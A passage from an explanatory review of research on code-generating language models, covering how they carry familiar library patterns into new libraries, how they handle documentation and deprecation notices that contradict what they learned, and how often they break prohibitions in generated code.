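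The researchers took 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub and put a statement of this kind before each one. They then compared the probability each model gave to the original body, which was now wrong, with the probability it gave to a corrected version. Every model they tested this way gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In two families, OPT and the original GPT-3, this bias was stronger in larger models. The CodeGen models, which specialise in code, showed no clear change with size.

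Chat models had to choose between the two versions in a conversation. OpenAI's models, including GPT-4, chose correctly less than 4 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's between 10 and 18 per cent. Random choice would score 50 per cent, so the models were strongly biased towards the familiar text, and ignorance of how the exchange works would not explain their scores.

Some newer models did no better. *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models* (Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani, 2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 1.65 per cent and GPT-4.1-nano 2.80 per cent. When asked to reason in writing before answering, they scored 1.90 and 14.35 per cent. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically to reason at length, scored 94.0 per cent, although the researchers ran it on only a tenth of the items because of the cost. Models can therefore overcome the preference for the usual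 text, at least when they work through the problem first.

The identifier swap does not show whether the familiar names caused the trouble or any unusual rule would have. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave 11 models a program in a small version of C, with formal rules for what each symbol does, and asked for the final values of the variables. In one condition, the rules swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. In another, symbols from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar ones, and only the rules defined them.

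The table shows accuracy on short programs that people had written, with one of the two rule notations in the study.

| Model | Usual meanings (%) | Exchanged meanings (%) | New symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, with written reasoning | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Llama lost 19 percentage points when it had to learn new symbols and 72 when familiar symbols changed their meanings. For most models, a familiar symbol with a new meaning was much harder than a new symbol, even though the new symbols may have been at a disadvantage. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) notes that models split each new symbol into several tokens, and that the short programs in the new script were about 75 per cent longer in tokens.

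Gemini-2.5-pro had almost no difficulty with exchanged meanings in short programs but struggled with them in long ones. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69 per cent with the usual meanings, 49 per cent with new symbols and 26 per cent with exchanged meanings. A strong model can apply an unfamiliar rule for a while, then fall back on the usual meaning somewhere in a long program.

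These results suggest that a library that reuses well-known names for slightly different behaviour is riskier than one with entirely new names. In Polars, `sort` and `join` would then be riskier than methods with no pandas counterpart. This is an extrapolation, because Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to work out what a program does, and the identifier swap involved Python's own functions. Polars users also rarely supply a formal definition of every method.

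Experiments that change only the names in a program give mixed results. *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F* (2025) tested models on type inference, which means working out what kinds of values a function accepts and returns. It reports that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept only about 64 and 62 per cent of their original accuracy after identifiers were renamed, and no other model kept more. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) found that three small models predicted a program's output slightly better after variables were renamed. Llama 3.2's score, for example, rose from 26.5 to 37.5 per cent. Rewriting a loop as a series of separate steps cut its score to 6.6 per cent.

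The kind of name may explain part of this difference. Programmers choose variable names freely, so the same operation appears in training data with many different variable names. A library function's name is fixed and appears repeatedly with the same arguments. Function names should therefore influence the code that follows more than variable names do, although neither experiment compared them.

### Libraries that do the same job

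To test whether shared purpose leads to borrowing, researchers need a library that does the same work as a familiar one under different names. Zan, Chen and colleagues (2023) made two such libraries in *Private-Library-Oriented Code Generation with Large Language Models* by renaming pandas as `monkey` and NumPy as `beatnum`, and changing the names inside them. For example, a pandas `DataFrame` became a `KnowledgeFrame`, and its method `isin`, which checks whether values belong to a list, became `iscontain`. They then adapted 101 existing problems for each library to the new names.

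The renaming was thorough. *When Language Model Meets Private Library* (2022), an earlier paper on the same libraries, lists `head`, `drop`, `fillna` and even the variable name `df` among the changed words. The functions still do exactly what they did before, so a model that knows pandas already knows how to solve the problem and lacks only the new names.

Zan and colleagues report that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, wrote a correct call to `isin` for pandas but could not write the matching call for `monkey`, a renamed version of pandas. The model's skill with pandas was tied to the pandas names. Because the original and renamed problems match, researchers can compare a model's results on the two sets. *ToolCoder* (2023) evaluates its model on both.

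A lower score on the renamed problems would show that the model depends on familiar names, but it would not by itself show that the model borrows from pandas. A program can fail because the model wrote `isin` on a `KnowledgeFrame`, invented a name that neither library uses, or chose the wrong operation. To measure borrowing, a researcher would have to count how often the original pandas names appear in code for `monkey`. Because the renaming removed most of the shared function names, those cases would be good evidence that similar behavior between libraries is enough to cause borrowing.

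Unlike artificially renamed libraries, a real new library usually keeps some names from an older one. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on two real libraries that were too recent for them to have learned well. One, `ndonnx`, works with arrays of numbers and shares many function names with NumPy. The researchers gave each model the full signature and description of every function that a task required.

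Documentation helped DeepSeek-V3, but the model still failed most tasks at the first attempt. The share it solved rose from 27.2 to 37.9 per cent for `ndonnx` and from 30.0 to 39.0 per cent for `numba-cuda`. The scores without documentation do not prove that the model knew the libraries, because some tasks can be solved in ordinary Python. Zhang and colleagues examined the failures and found that models often left out a necessary function or called it incorrectly, even when its description was in the prompt.

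One of their examples looks very much like carry-over. The task was to divide one array by another and put a fallback value wherever the divisor was zero. The prompt gave the signature `ndonnx.where(cond, a, b)`, which takes a condition and two alternatives. A smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, wrote these two lines:

```python
zero_denominator = ndonnx.where(y == 0)
quotient = ndonnx.where(zero_denominator, fallback, quotient)
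```

The program stopped at the first line because two arguments were missing. The second line uses all three arguments in the right order, so Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the model misread the signature, is unlikely to be the whole explanation. NumPy's `where` also accepts a condition alone, in which case it returns the positions where the condition is true. The one-argument call would have been valid NumPy, and a model familiar with NumPy code will have seen it many times.

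The same explanation fits another of their examples, in which the model called `ndonnx.multiply` without first converting the input to an `ndonnx` array, as the library requires. NumPy's `multiply` accepts ordinary lists and numbers and converts them itself. If the model was following NumPy, it carried over the reliance on automatic conversion without using a wrong name.

These are two cases from one small model, and Zhang and colleagues do not connect either with NumPy. In both, the functions share a name and a purpose with their NumPy counterparts, so we can't separate the effect of the name from that of the purpose. The correct signatures were in the prompt, which suggests that a lack of information wasn't the only cause.

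### Choosing pandas and writing like pandas

How often a library appears in training data may affect both which library a model chooses and how it writes code once a library is chosen. A model that imports pandas when the user has no preference has chosen a familiar library, and its pandas code may be entirely correct. Carry-over is a separate behaviour that happens after the choice, when the model writes Polars code in the style of pandas.

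In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) examined which libraries models choose. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2. Newer systems have since overtaken all eight. The main library test used 525 Python tasks that did not name the library used in the reference solution. The researchers told the models to use some external library and collected three answers from each model for each task.

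All eight models used NumPy, pandas and the plotting library Matplotlib more than any other libraries. For 58 per cent of the tasks, at least one answer used pandas, but no answer to any task used Polars. NumPy appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not include it. This suggests that the models often used NumPy by default, though doing so is not necessarily an error, since a task can have several good solutions. The instruction to use an external library may have encouraged this, although variations in the wording gave similar results.

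The preference extended to whole projects. When Twist and colleagues asked models for starter code for a web server, 88 per cent of the answers used Flask, a framework from 2010, and 9 per cent used the newer FastAPI. The models also used Python for 90 to 97 per cent of general tasks that left the language open. In five projects where speed or close control of the machine mattered, such as a trading platform with very short delays, Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust.

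The models could name a more suitable language for a project and still write Python, so a lack of information about the alternatives does not explain the choice. When Twist and colleagues asked them to rank the best languages for the same five projects, the top recommendation matched the language the models used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. Similarly, a model could state the correct Polars argument in answer to a question and then write the pandas one in a program.

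Twist and colleagues suspect that models prefer Python because of their training data. They note that Python did not have the most contributors on GitHub until 2024, so an even sample of GitHub should have produced a more balanced choice of languages. They infer that developers probably include extra Python in the training data or encourage its use in later stages of training. Testing this would require training models on different mixtures of code, which they did not do, and most companies do not publish what their training data contains.

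Models seem to prefer popular libraries even when answering new questions, which suggests that they don't simply repeat libraries from memorised answers. *How Robust are LLM-Generated Library Imports?* (2025) compared older Stack Overflow questions with questions that the models were unlikely to have seen. The libraries in the models' answers were about equally popular in both groups, with medians of 3,308 and 4,206 GitHub stars, and the difference was not statistically significant.

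Existing code in a project may weaken the influence of a familiar library. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents, which can read a user's project files, use a wider range of libraries. A project that already imports Polars gives the model many examples of Polars code, which settle the choice of library and make the context less like pandas code.

A user who writes "use Polars" in an empty project decides only which library the model uses. The model must then write code for a library that it would not have picked and that appears less often in its training data, for a task done mostly in pandas in that data. A prohibition on pandas has the same effect if the model follows it. Following the instruction may therefore make the model more likely to carry pandas patterns into the new code, because it can no longer fall back on pandas itself.

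## When the documentation in the prompt contradicts what the model learned

When a function is absent from a model's training data, documentation in the prompt supplies the missing facts. In a knowledge conflict, the documentation contradicts something the model has learned. This happens, for example, when a user pastes in the Polars 2.0 upgrade guide and the model has learned only the older argument name `join_nulls`.

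If the model still writes `join_nulls` with the guide in its prompt, the learned pattern outweighed the correct information. Without the guide, a model that writes `join_nulls` may never have seen the new name in training. The faulty line is the same in both cases, so researchers can identify a conflict only if they know what the model had already learned. Some use library changes made after the model was trained. Others ask the model for code first and then write a prompt that contradicts its answer.

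### Library changes that came after training

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, collected 270 changes to eight Python libraries, including NumPy, pandas, SciPy and PyTorch, from versions released after December 2023. They tested 11 models with earlier knowledge cutoffs: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They chose old models because a newer one might have learned the changes in training and so face no conflict. The results show how these models handled contradictory information, but they are a poor guide to how often a current model gets NumPy 2 wrong.

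In 45 of the 270 cases, the library's developers had deprecated or removed a function and recommended another. In 128, they had changed a function's name, arguments or return value. The remaining 97 involved new functions. Documentation for a new function doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, although the model may know an older function that does nearly the same thing.

In each prompt, Ashik and colleagues described the change and asked for a short program that demonstrates it. One description, for example, said that SciPy had removed `histogram` from its main namespace and that programmers should call `numpy.histogram` directly. In one condition they also included the official documentation, with the signature and usage notes. They first measured adoption, counting any program that made at least partial use of the change. They used GPT-5 mini to classify the programs, and its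 labels matched those of human annotators on 91.4 per cent of a sample of 1,000. They then ran the programs that had adopted the change, using the exact library version concerned.

| What the prompt contained | Programs that adopted the change (%) | Adopting programs that ran (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 74.64 | 42.55 |
| Description and documentation | 92.87 | 66.36 |

The last column leaves out every program that ignored the change. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all programs that both adopted the change and ran, which is about 62 per cent with documentation (0.9287 × 0.6636) and 32 per cent without. The 62 per cent figure is slightly high, because the averages weight the three types of change equally and the hardest type was also the most numerous. The paper's counts add up to 1,712 working programs out of 2,970, or 58 per cent. By the same count, GPT-4o mini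 reached 72 per cent and the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model 32 per cent.

Some models often failed to follow a plain recommendation unless the prompt also included the documentation. For deprecated functions, CodeLlama-13B used the recommended alternative in only 15.56 per cent of programs when given the description alone, but in 88.89 per cent when also given the documentation. In the `histogram` example, the description already names the alternative. The documentation adds the signature and examples, but it also repeats the new name several times, which may have helped as much as the details.

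### Why changed arguments were the hardest

With documentation, models adopted 87.14 per cent of the modifications, and 58.19 per cent of the adopting programs ran, both the lowest rates among the three types of change. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function creates a stronger conflict than a new name does. When only an argument has changed, everything up to the opening bracket matches code the model saw in training, where the old arguments come next. A deprecated function, by contrast, has to be replaced by one with a different name, often a name the model already knew.

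The remaining failures fit this explanation. In the best condition, which added two prompting techniques to the documentation, 195 programs still didn't adopt the change. By the counts in the paper's tables, 173 of them concerned modifications, 19 new functions and three deprecations. In 43.4 per cent of the failures on modifications, the model called the right function but ignored the change to its arguments.

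Documentation could even make the code worse. Among CodeLlama-13B's programs that adopted a modification, the share that ran fell from 41.90 per cent with the description alone to 14.29 per cent with the documentation. GPT-4o mini's share fell from 77.69 to 70.16 per cent. The cause is unclear, but adding correct information to the prompt doesn't always produce better code.

Ashik and colleagues also classified the 195 programs by what went wrong. In 42.1 per cent the model omitted the change altogether, in 16.4 per cent it used only the old function, and in 12.3 per cent it mixed old and new. The figure of 16.4 per cent probably understates the pull of learned code, because some of the omissions also contain an older function. In the paper's main example of an omission, the prompt asked for a program using `unique_values`, a function that NumPy added in version 2.0 in June 2024. GPT-4o mini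 wrote:

```python
array = np.array([1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5])
unique_values = np.unique(array)
print("Unique values in the array:", unique_values)
```

Although the documentation was in the prompt, the model called the older function `np.unique` and used the new function's name, `unique_values`, for a variable. Before 2024, programmers presumably often gave that name to the result of `np.unique`, so the model put it where older programs had it. GPT-4o mini made the same mistake when the prompt also told it to reason first and check its work.

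That program runs and prints the right values because `np.unique` still exists in NumPy 2. Its only fault is that it doesn't demonstrate `unique_values`. In a real project, the substitution would probably do no harm, unlike a call to a removed function.

### Errors after adoption, and self-checking

In the best condition, another 781 programs adopted the change and then failed to run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6 per cent of these failures. In about 16 per cent, the model made a false assumption about the function's behaviour, such as its return type. However, 47.9 per cent were unrelated to the change and came mostly from syntax errors and similar slips. Weak models make such slips in any code, so knowledge conflict can explain only part of the gap between adopting a change and writing a working program.

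Even the failures related to the change need not come from a conflict between the documentation and what the model learned. GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new function `cubature`, which computes integrals, with the option `rule='genz-malek'`. Ashik and colleagues count this as an invented value, but it differs by only one letter from a valid option, `genz-malik`. Because the function was new, the model had not learned an older way to call it.

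The first prompting technique was to have the model analyse the description and documentation in writing before it produced any code. This raised the share of adopting programs that ran by only 2.34 per cent in relative terms. The second, self-reflection, was to have the model check its finished program for the deprecated function, missing arguments, invented arguments and invalid Python, and rewrite it if any check failed. Together, the two techniques raised the share by a relative 11.33 per cent, from 66.4 to about 73.9 per cent. Among all 2,970 programs, the share that worked rose from 58 to 67 per cent.

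Self-reflection hardly changed the adoption rate. Most of its benefit came on modified and new functions, where models had adopted the change but made mistakes in the call. Ashik and colleagues think that comparing finished code with the documentation lets a model find errors it couldn't avoid while writing. That is plausible, since the finished call and the correct signature are both in the context. But the self-reflection instruction also listed the likely mistakes, and a model might have avoided some of them if it had seen the list before writing. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reviewing the code from the effect of the list.

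### Notices that a function no longer exists

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, deliberately created conflicts between the prompt and what the model had learned. They gave short Python problems to three Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and noted which functions and operators each model used. They then gave the model the same problem again, with a notice that Python had deprecated and removed one of those functions or operators. In a separate condition, the notice also named a replacement with the same behaviour, such as `new_sorted` for `sorted`.

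The table shows how the models responded to the notice, as percentages of their answers. In the replacement condition, the remaining answers used neither function.

| Model | Kept the "removed" function | Kept the "removed" operator | With a replacement: old function only | With a replacement: new function only | With a replacement: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 94.9 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
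| Llama 3 3B | 84.4 | 91.9 | 75.8 | 9.4 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 82.6 | 89.4 | 52.2 | 25.7 | 13.8 |

All three models mostly behaved as before. The replacement made a clear difference to the largest model, which used the old function alone in about half of its answers, down from four fifths.

Bae and colleagues conclude that naming a replacement in the notice may make models less successful. Code that followed the notice was less likely to be correct when the notice named a replacement. For the 8B model, 81 per cent of the answers that avoided the old function passed the tests when the notice named no replacement, compared with 55 per cent when it did. But working code that followed the notice made up 14.1 per cent of all answers in both cases. Naming a replacement led the model to follow the notice more often, but the additional attempts failed.

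The scoring also made it hard for mixed answers, which used both functions, to pass. They had to pass the tests in ordinary Python, where `new_sorted` doesn't exist, and in a modified version where `sorted` raises an error. A program that calls both functions could hardly pass in either version, so the mixed answers' success rate of zero is weak evidence that the replacement confused the models.

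### Whether ignoring a false notice is an error

The notices in Bae and colleagues' study were untrue. Python has not removed `sorted` or its basic operators, and a user who runs the code in ordinary Python is better off if the model ignores the notice. The study's scoring reflects this by counting an answer that kept the old function as correct if it passed the ordinary tests. In the study by Ashik and colleagues, the notices were true, and a program that called a removed function would stop with an error.

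Whether a model was right to resist a notice also depends on how the notice was worded. Some notices said that the most recent version of Python had removed the function, a factual claim that a model could have good reason to doubt. Others asked the model to imagine a language like Python but without the function. A model that uses the function in that imaginary language has made a mistake, because the user has set the rules. The published results combine the wordings, so they don't show how much of the resistance was justified.

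The two larger models kept using a "removed" operator more often than a "removed" function. This is compatible with justified doubt about the documentation, since Python is much less likely to drop an operator than a function. But operators are also harder to avoid than functions like `sorted`, because few useful programs can do without `+` or `==`.

Bae and colleagues' notices also contained no explicit instruction to stop using the function. The model had to infer one from the statement that nobody could call it any more. A prohibition on a function that still works is different because it makes no factual claim that a model could treat as false.

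### Larger models followed the context more in code and less in factual questions

The share of answers that avoided the "removed" function rose with model size, from 5.1 per cent for the 1B model to 15.6 per cent for the 3B and 17.4 per cent for the 8B. On factual questions, however, Bae and colleagues found that larger models followed the prompt less often. When a prompt stated a false capital for a country and then asked for the capital, the 1B model gave the false answer 47.7 per cent of the time, the 3B model 7.6 per cent and the 8B model 0.5 per cent. For winners of Olympic events, the rates were 100, 95.2 and 76.7 per cent. The paper concludes that larger models generally rely more on learned knowledge, which fits its results for factual questions but not for code.

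Differences in what the models have learned probably explain much of the pattern in the factual questions. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran similar tests on 31 models and also found that larger ones tended to keep their learned answers. They then asked the same questions without a false statement in the prompt, and many small models couldn't answer them. The GPT-2 models and the smaller Pythia models, both from older families, could not name the author of any book in the test. Such a model copies the answer in the prompt because it has learned no other, not because it gives the prompt more weight than a learned answer. The same is likely true of the 1B Llama model on the questions about Olympic winners.

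In the coding experiment, every model had already used the function in its first answer, so not knowing the function could not make a small model more likely to drop it. Following the notice also took more skill than copying a city's name, because the model had to solve the problem without the function. Only about a quarter of the 1B model's answers without the function passed the tests, compared with 81 per cent of the 8B model's.

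That cannot be the whole explanation. In the replacement condition, the model only had to write `new_sorted` instead of `sorted` and could keep the same method, yet the 1B model used the new function alone in just 1.9 per cent of its answers. Small models may also be worse at applying a statement at the start of a prompt to one call in the middle of a program.

An older experiment supports the idea that larger models are better at acting on notices in code. In *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) took cases where a model had suggested a deprecated function, added a code comment with a deprecation notice and the name of the replacement, and let the model try again. The share of new suggestions that used the replacement ranged from 25.7 to 97.2 per cent across models, and larger models generally did better. The notices were true and appeared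 immediately before the line in question, which may be why the best rates are so much higher than those for the Llama models.

Both patterns could still change with the wording of the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question could shift the share of learned answers by 80 percentage points or more in a single model. The later stages of training made the Qwen3 models less likely to keep learned answers, but made one version of the Ministral models more likely to keep them. Results from three sizes of Llama are therefore a narrow basis for any general rule about size.

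### Detecting and steering a conflict inside the model

Bae and colleagues also looked for signs of the conflict in the models' activations, the numbers computed at each layer as a model processes text. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect from the activations whether the model was relying on learned knowledge or on the contradictory context. Within one type of task, the probes were nearly perfect, reaching 100 per cent on code in the later layers of the two larger models. However, the code data consisted of equal numbers of conflicting and true statements, so a probe may have scored well partly by recognising the notice itself.

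In a more demanding test, Bae and colleagues trained the probe on factual questions and applied it to code. Its best accuracy was 80.65 per cent, at one layer of the 8B model. At most other layers it was close to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, and at one layer of the 3B model it fell to 28 per cent. They take the peak as a sign that larger models begin to represent conflict in a general way. Choosing the best of 32 layers makes the peak look more impressive, although three neighbouring layers also did better than chance.

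They then tried to steer the model towards either the notice or its learned code by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations or subtracting it from them. With the probe trained on factual questions, steering changed the 8B model's code in the intended direction in 12.6 per cent of cases. (The paper's abstract describes this figure as an improvement over a random baseline, but the results table gives it as the success rate itself.) Steering towards the learned code worked in 25.0 per cent of the relevant cases, but steering towards the notice worked in only 9.2 per cent. So even when a classifier can detect a signal in the activations, researchers may not be able to use it to control the output.

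### Old code and version numbers as context

Documentation often competes with the user's existing code as well as the model's training, because that code is also in the context and may follow the old version. In 2024, Wang and colleagues measured the effect of such code on seven models that are now long out of date, including CodeLlama and GPT-3.5. They took functions from public programs, cut each one off just before a call to a deprecated function or its modern replacement, and asked each model for the next line.

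Most of the suggestions used neither function. Of those that used one of the two, 25 to 38 per cent used the deprecated one. The models used the deprecated function in 70 to 90 per cent of cases when the surrounding code came from a program that had used it, but in 9 to 18 per cent when the code came from a program that had used the replacement. No prompt mentioned versions or deprecation, so the models were matching the style of the code before the gap.

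The models used the deprecated function especially often when it closely resembled its replacement. For example, PyTorch's developers moved `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq` and made similar changes to many related functions. The surrounding code looks the same for both names, so the model has little to distinguish them by. Across PyTorch, the models chose the deprecated function in roughly 50 to 70 per cent of cases. This agrees with the later finding by Ashik and colleagues that small changes to a familiar call are the hardest to adopt.

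A user can also simply name the library version. Several benchmarks test whether models can write code for a stated version. Islah and colleagues built the first GitChameleon benchmark from 116 such problems in Python. GPT-4o solved 39.9 per cent of them with ten attempts at each, according to a summary in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). Misra and colleagues released its successor, GitChameleon 2.0, in 2025, and the strongest models tested had success rates of 48 to 51 per cent, according to Ashik and colleagues. A model can fail these problems even when nothing in the prompt contradicts what it learned, because a version number doesn't show what changed.

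More recent results suggest that the version number alone adds almost nothing. Cipollone and colleagues gave models real code with a missing call and added information in steps. A description of the function, with its name removed, raised the share of correct calls by 10 to 20 percentage points. Adding a comment with the required version then produced no measurable improvement in any model family, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

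A model can use a version number only if it has learned which names and arguments belong to which version, but its training data mixes many versions, often without labels. A simpler explanation for the gain from the description is that it identified the function the programmer wanted. The description didn't correct outdated information, so the gain isn't evidence that these models follow documentation that contradicts what they learned.

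Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 5 to 10 percentage points worse on functions that had changed between versions than on stable ones. Unlike the models in this test, a coding agent could look up the documentation or inspect the installed library. Cipollone and colleagues argue that the test is still relevant because an agent looks something up only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and an old call that still runs doesn't reveal one.

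Two other benchmarks help to show what such scores measure:

- *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores each task strictly, accepting only current functions, and leniently, accepting deprecated ones that still work. The best of its specially adapted models scored 26.83 per cent on the strict measure and only 4.88 points more on the lenient one. Most of that model's failures therefore had some other cause than a deprecated call.
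- *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) tests the reverse problem, in which a project uses an older version of a library than the model expects. Its developers ran GPT-5.4's programs in both the old and the new version and discarded every task where the program worked in both. The tasks that remain are difficult by construction, so a score on them can't show how often the problem arises in ordinary work.

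### When newer models follow a document

The code experiments that put an explicit contradiction in the prompt used small or old models. Tests with factual questions provide some evidence about more recent ones. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a given film, and put a sentence with a wrong answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 98.4 per cent of the time.

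The models adopted the false answer less often when they had first answered the question themselves and the user then presented the same sentence as a new source that disagreed. Claude's rate fell to 85.1 per cent and GPT-5.5's to 84.0 per cent. Claude also switched less often on familiar subjects. It gave the false answer for 71.7 per cent of the best-known subjects and 95.3 per cent of the most obscure, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages.

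Coding sessions often resemble this second condition. If a model has already written `join_nulls` several times when the user pastes in the upgrade guide, its earlier code is part of the context, and `join_nulls` is a name it has seen very often. By analogy, the guide should have less effect then than at the start of the session. The analogy may not hold, because an argument name in a program is not much like an answer to a question about a film.

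In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that another recent model, GPT-5.2, was more resistant to text that contradicted what it had learned. They identified what each model had learned, wrote passages that agreed or disagreed with it, and varied the task. On multiple-choice questions that the model was supposed to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 percentage points lower when an implausible passage contradicted what it had learned than when the passage agreed, the largest gap among the six models tested. When the task was to copy a sentence from the passage, a contradiction made little difference for any model.

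Differences between the two studies could explain the contrast. Jeripity Venkata's false answers were mostly believable because he replaced one director with another. Sun and colleagues' implausible passages could be absurd, and one attributed the grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. The format also differed, because GPT-5.2 had to write an explanation before choosing an answer, which gave it another opportunity to use what it had learned. Correct documentation for a library seldom looks absurd, so the results for believable statements probably better predict how a model treats an upgrade guide.

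Sun and colleagues also found that repeating a passage several times increased models' reliance on it about as much as adding a carefully written explanation did. This fits the suggestion that CodeLlama-13B adopted more replacements because the documentation repeated their names.

A model that always followed the prompt would also follow wrong or irrelevant text in it. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, a plausible passage that contradicted that knowledge cut its accuracy from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent. GPT-4o showed the same weakness in code when Jain and colleagues gave it documentation for the wrong function. A user who wants a model to follow the upgrade guide may not want it to follow an old tutorial that a search tool finds.

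The user can influence this choice by stating which source should take priority. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, all five models gave the document's answer essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer 6.1 per cent of the time and Claude 7.6 per cent, but DeepSeek V3 still gave it 70.8 per cent of the time. No other change in the study had such a large effect. But these were short answers that each required a single decision, and a program that joins tables twenty times gives the model twenty opportunities to write `join_nulls`.

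## How often models break prohibitions in code

Models usually obey an instruction not to use a library, function or technique. In one of the few detailed studies of such instructions in code, models met about 97 per cent of all constraints, and two rules about styling web pages accounted for most of the failures.

### What a prohibition rules out

A program satisfies a prohibition if it doesn't use the forbidden item, whatever else it does. An empty file satisfies "do not use pandas", so researchers who test prohibitions must also check that the code performs the requested task.

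A positive instruction such as "use Polars" requires an item to be present and says nothing about other items. An exclusive instruction such as "use only Polars" does both, since it requires Polars and rules out every other table library, including those the user hasn't named. The same program can therefore obey one instruction and break another:

| Program | "Use Polars" | "Do not use pandas" | "Use only Polars" |
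|---|---|---|---|
| Polars throughout | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Polars, with pandas for one step | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks |
| Plain Python without a table library | Breaks | Obeys | Breaks |
| pandas throughout | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |

Unlike a deprecation notice, which may be wrong about the library, these three instructions only state what the user wants.

"Do not use pandas" doesn't specify an alternative, so the model could choose Polars, Python's built-in `csv` module or a database. The scope of the ban is also unclear. For example, it may or may not cover conversions with `to_pandas()` or the use of pandas in a test file that never reaches the server.

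### 47 failures in 1,482 checks

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested whether short codes could replace long written constraints without making models less likely to comply. The main experiment used twelve programming tasks: four web interfaces, four server programs and four Python tools. Each task had six constraints, two of which Tang marked in advance as "counter-intuitive", meaning they opposed what a model would probably do by default. For example, one server task prohibited `asyncio.Queue`, Python's built-in queue for programs that do several things at once.

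In each run, one model wrote a design document, a second wrote the code, and a third audited it. Tang started 252 runs with seven combinations of models, and 247 finished. A scoring program then searched the code for imports and other patterns that showed whether it met each constraint.

The code failed 47 of the 1,482 checks, or 3.2 per cent. Tang reports that the code met 99.8 per cent of the ordinary constraints and 90.5 per cent of those that went against the model's default. Only one of the 47 failures involved an ordinary constraint.

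The way Tang wrote the constraints made no detectable difference to compliance. Each task's list was written in short codes such as `[Y]CSS_MODULES [!Y]NO_TW`, in brief phrases, and in full sentences. Compliance was 97.2, 96.3 and 97.0 per cent respectively. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the codes and the full sentences ran from −2.6 to +2.1 percentage points, so a large effect is unlikely.

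In smaller experiments with an Opus model from Anthropic and a DeepSeek model, Tang gave the model that wrote the code only the design document, without the original constraints. Compliance stayed at 94.4 per cent for Opus and fell from 98.5 to 95.8 per cent for DeepSeek, a difference too small to interpret with about a dozen runs per condition. The design document restated the constraints in ordinary prose, which was apparently enough to keep compliance high.

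All three versions stated the same rules as prohibitions. For example, "NO_TW" is a shorter way to write "do not use Tailwind". The experiment therefore shows that length and layout mattered little, but it did not test whether a prohibition works worse than a positive instruction with the same effect.

### Two styling rules

Two constraints accounted for 36 of the 47 failures. Both concerned styling components in React, a JavaScript library for web interfaces. A programmer can write colours and sizes in a component's code as inline styles, or keep them in a separate stylesheet that the component imports, as CSS Modules requires. On a to-do board that had to use CSS Modules, the models wrote inline styles in 17 of 21 runs. On another task that prohibited inline styles, they used them alongside Tailwind, a library of ready-made styles, in 19 of 21 runs.

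Without these two constraints, 11 failures remain in 1,440 checks (less than 1 per cent). Among the constraints Tang expected to oppose the default, 10 remain in 452 checks (about 2 per cent). The models broke those two constraints nearly every time but rarely broke the others, so the average of 90.5 per cent describes hardly any individual constraint.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 commits by coding agents in real projects with the projects' written instructions for agents. Here too, the agents followed some instructions consistently and others almost never.

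The to-do board is a poor test, however, because it required CSS Modules, which need a stylesheet in a second file, and also required the whole program to fit in one file. No program could fully satisfy both constraints, and inline styles are an obvious way to keep a component in one file. Tang acknowledges the conflict and classes five failures on this task as contested. Adding those five to the 17 attributed to the models' defaults gives 22 failures of one constraint in 21 runs, so the categories overlap or one of the counts is wrong.

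The breakdown by format contains a second discrepancy. For one of the two constraints that Tang marked as opposing the default, the reported failure rates in the three formats are 17.1, 12.3 and 16.9 per cent, but the reported overall rate is 8.1 per cent. The overall rate can't be lower than the rates in all three formats. This probably doesn't change the main result, because overall compliance is similar across the formats, but the breakdown by constraint and format is unreliable.

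### How far to trust the scoring

The scoring program first reported 73 failures. Tang corrected one rule, which removed six, and a review of the remaining 67 removed another 20. Broken bans are hard to detect automatically. The program had, for instance, counted forbidden words in comments as violations and confused variable names with module names. A search for `urllib` would flag the comment `# does not use urllib` even though the code obeys the ban.

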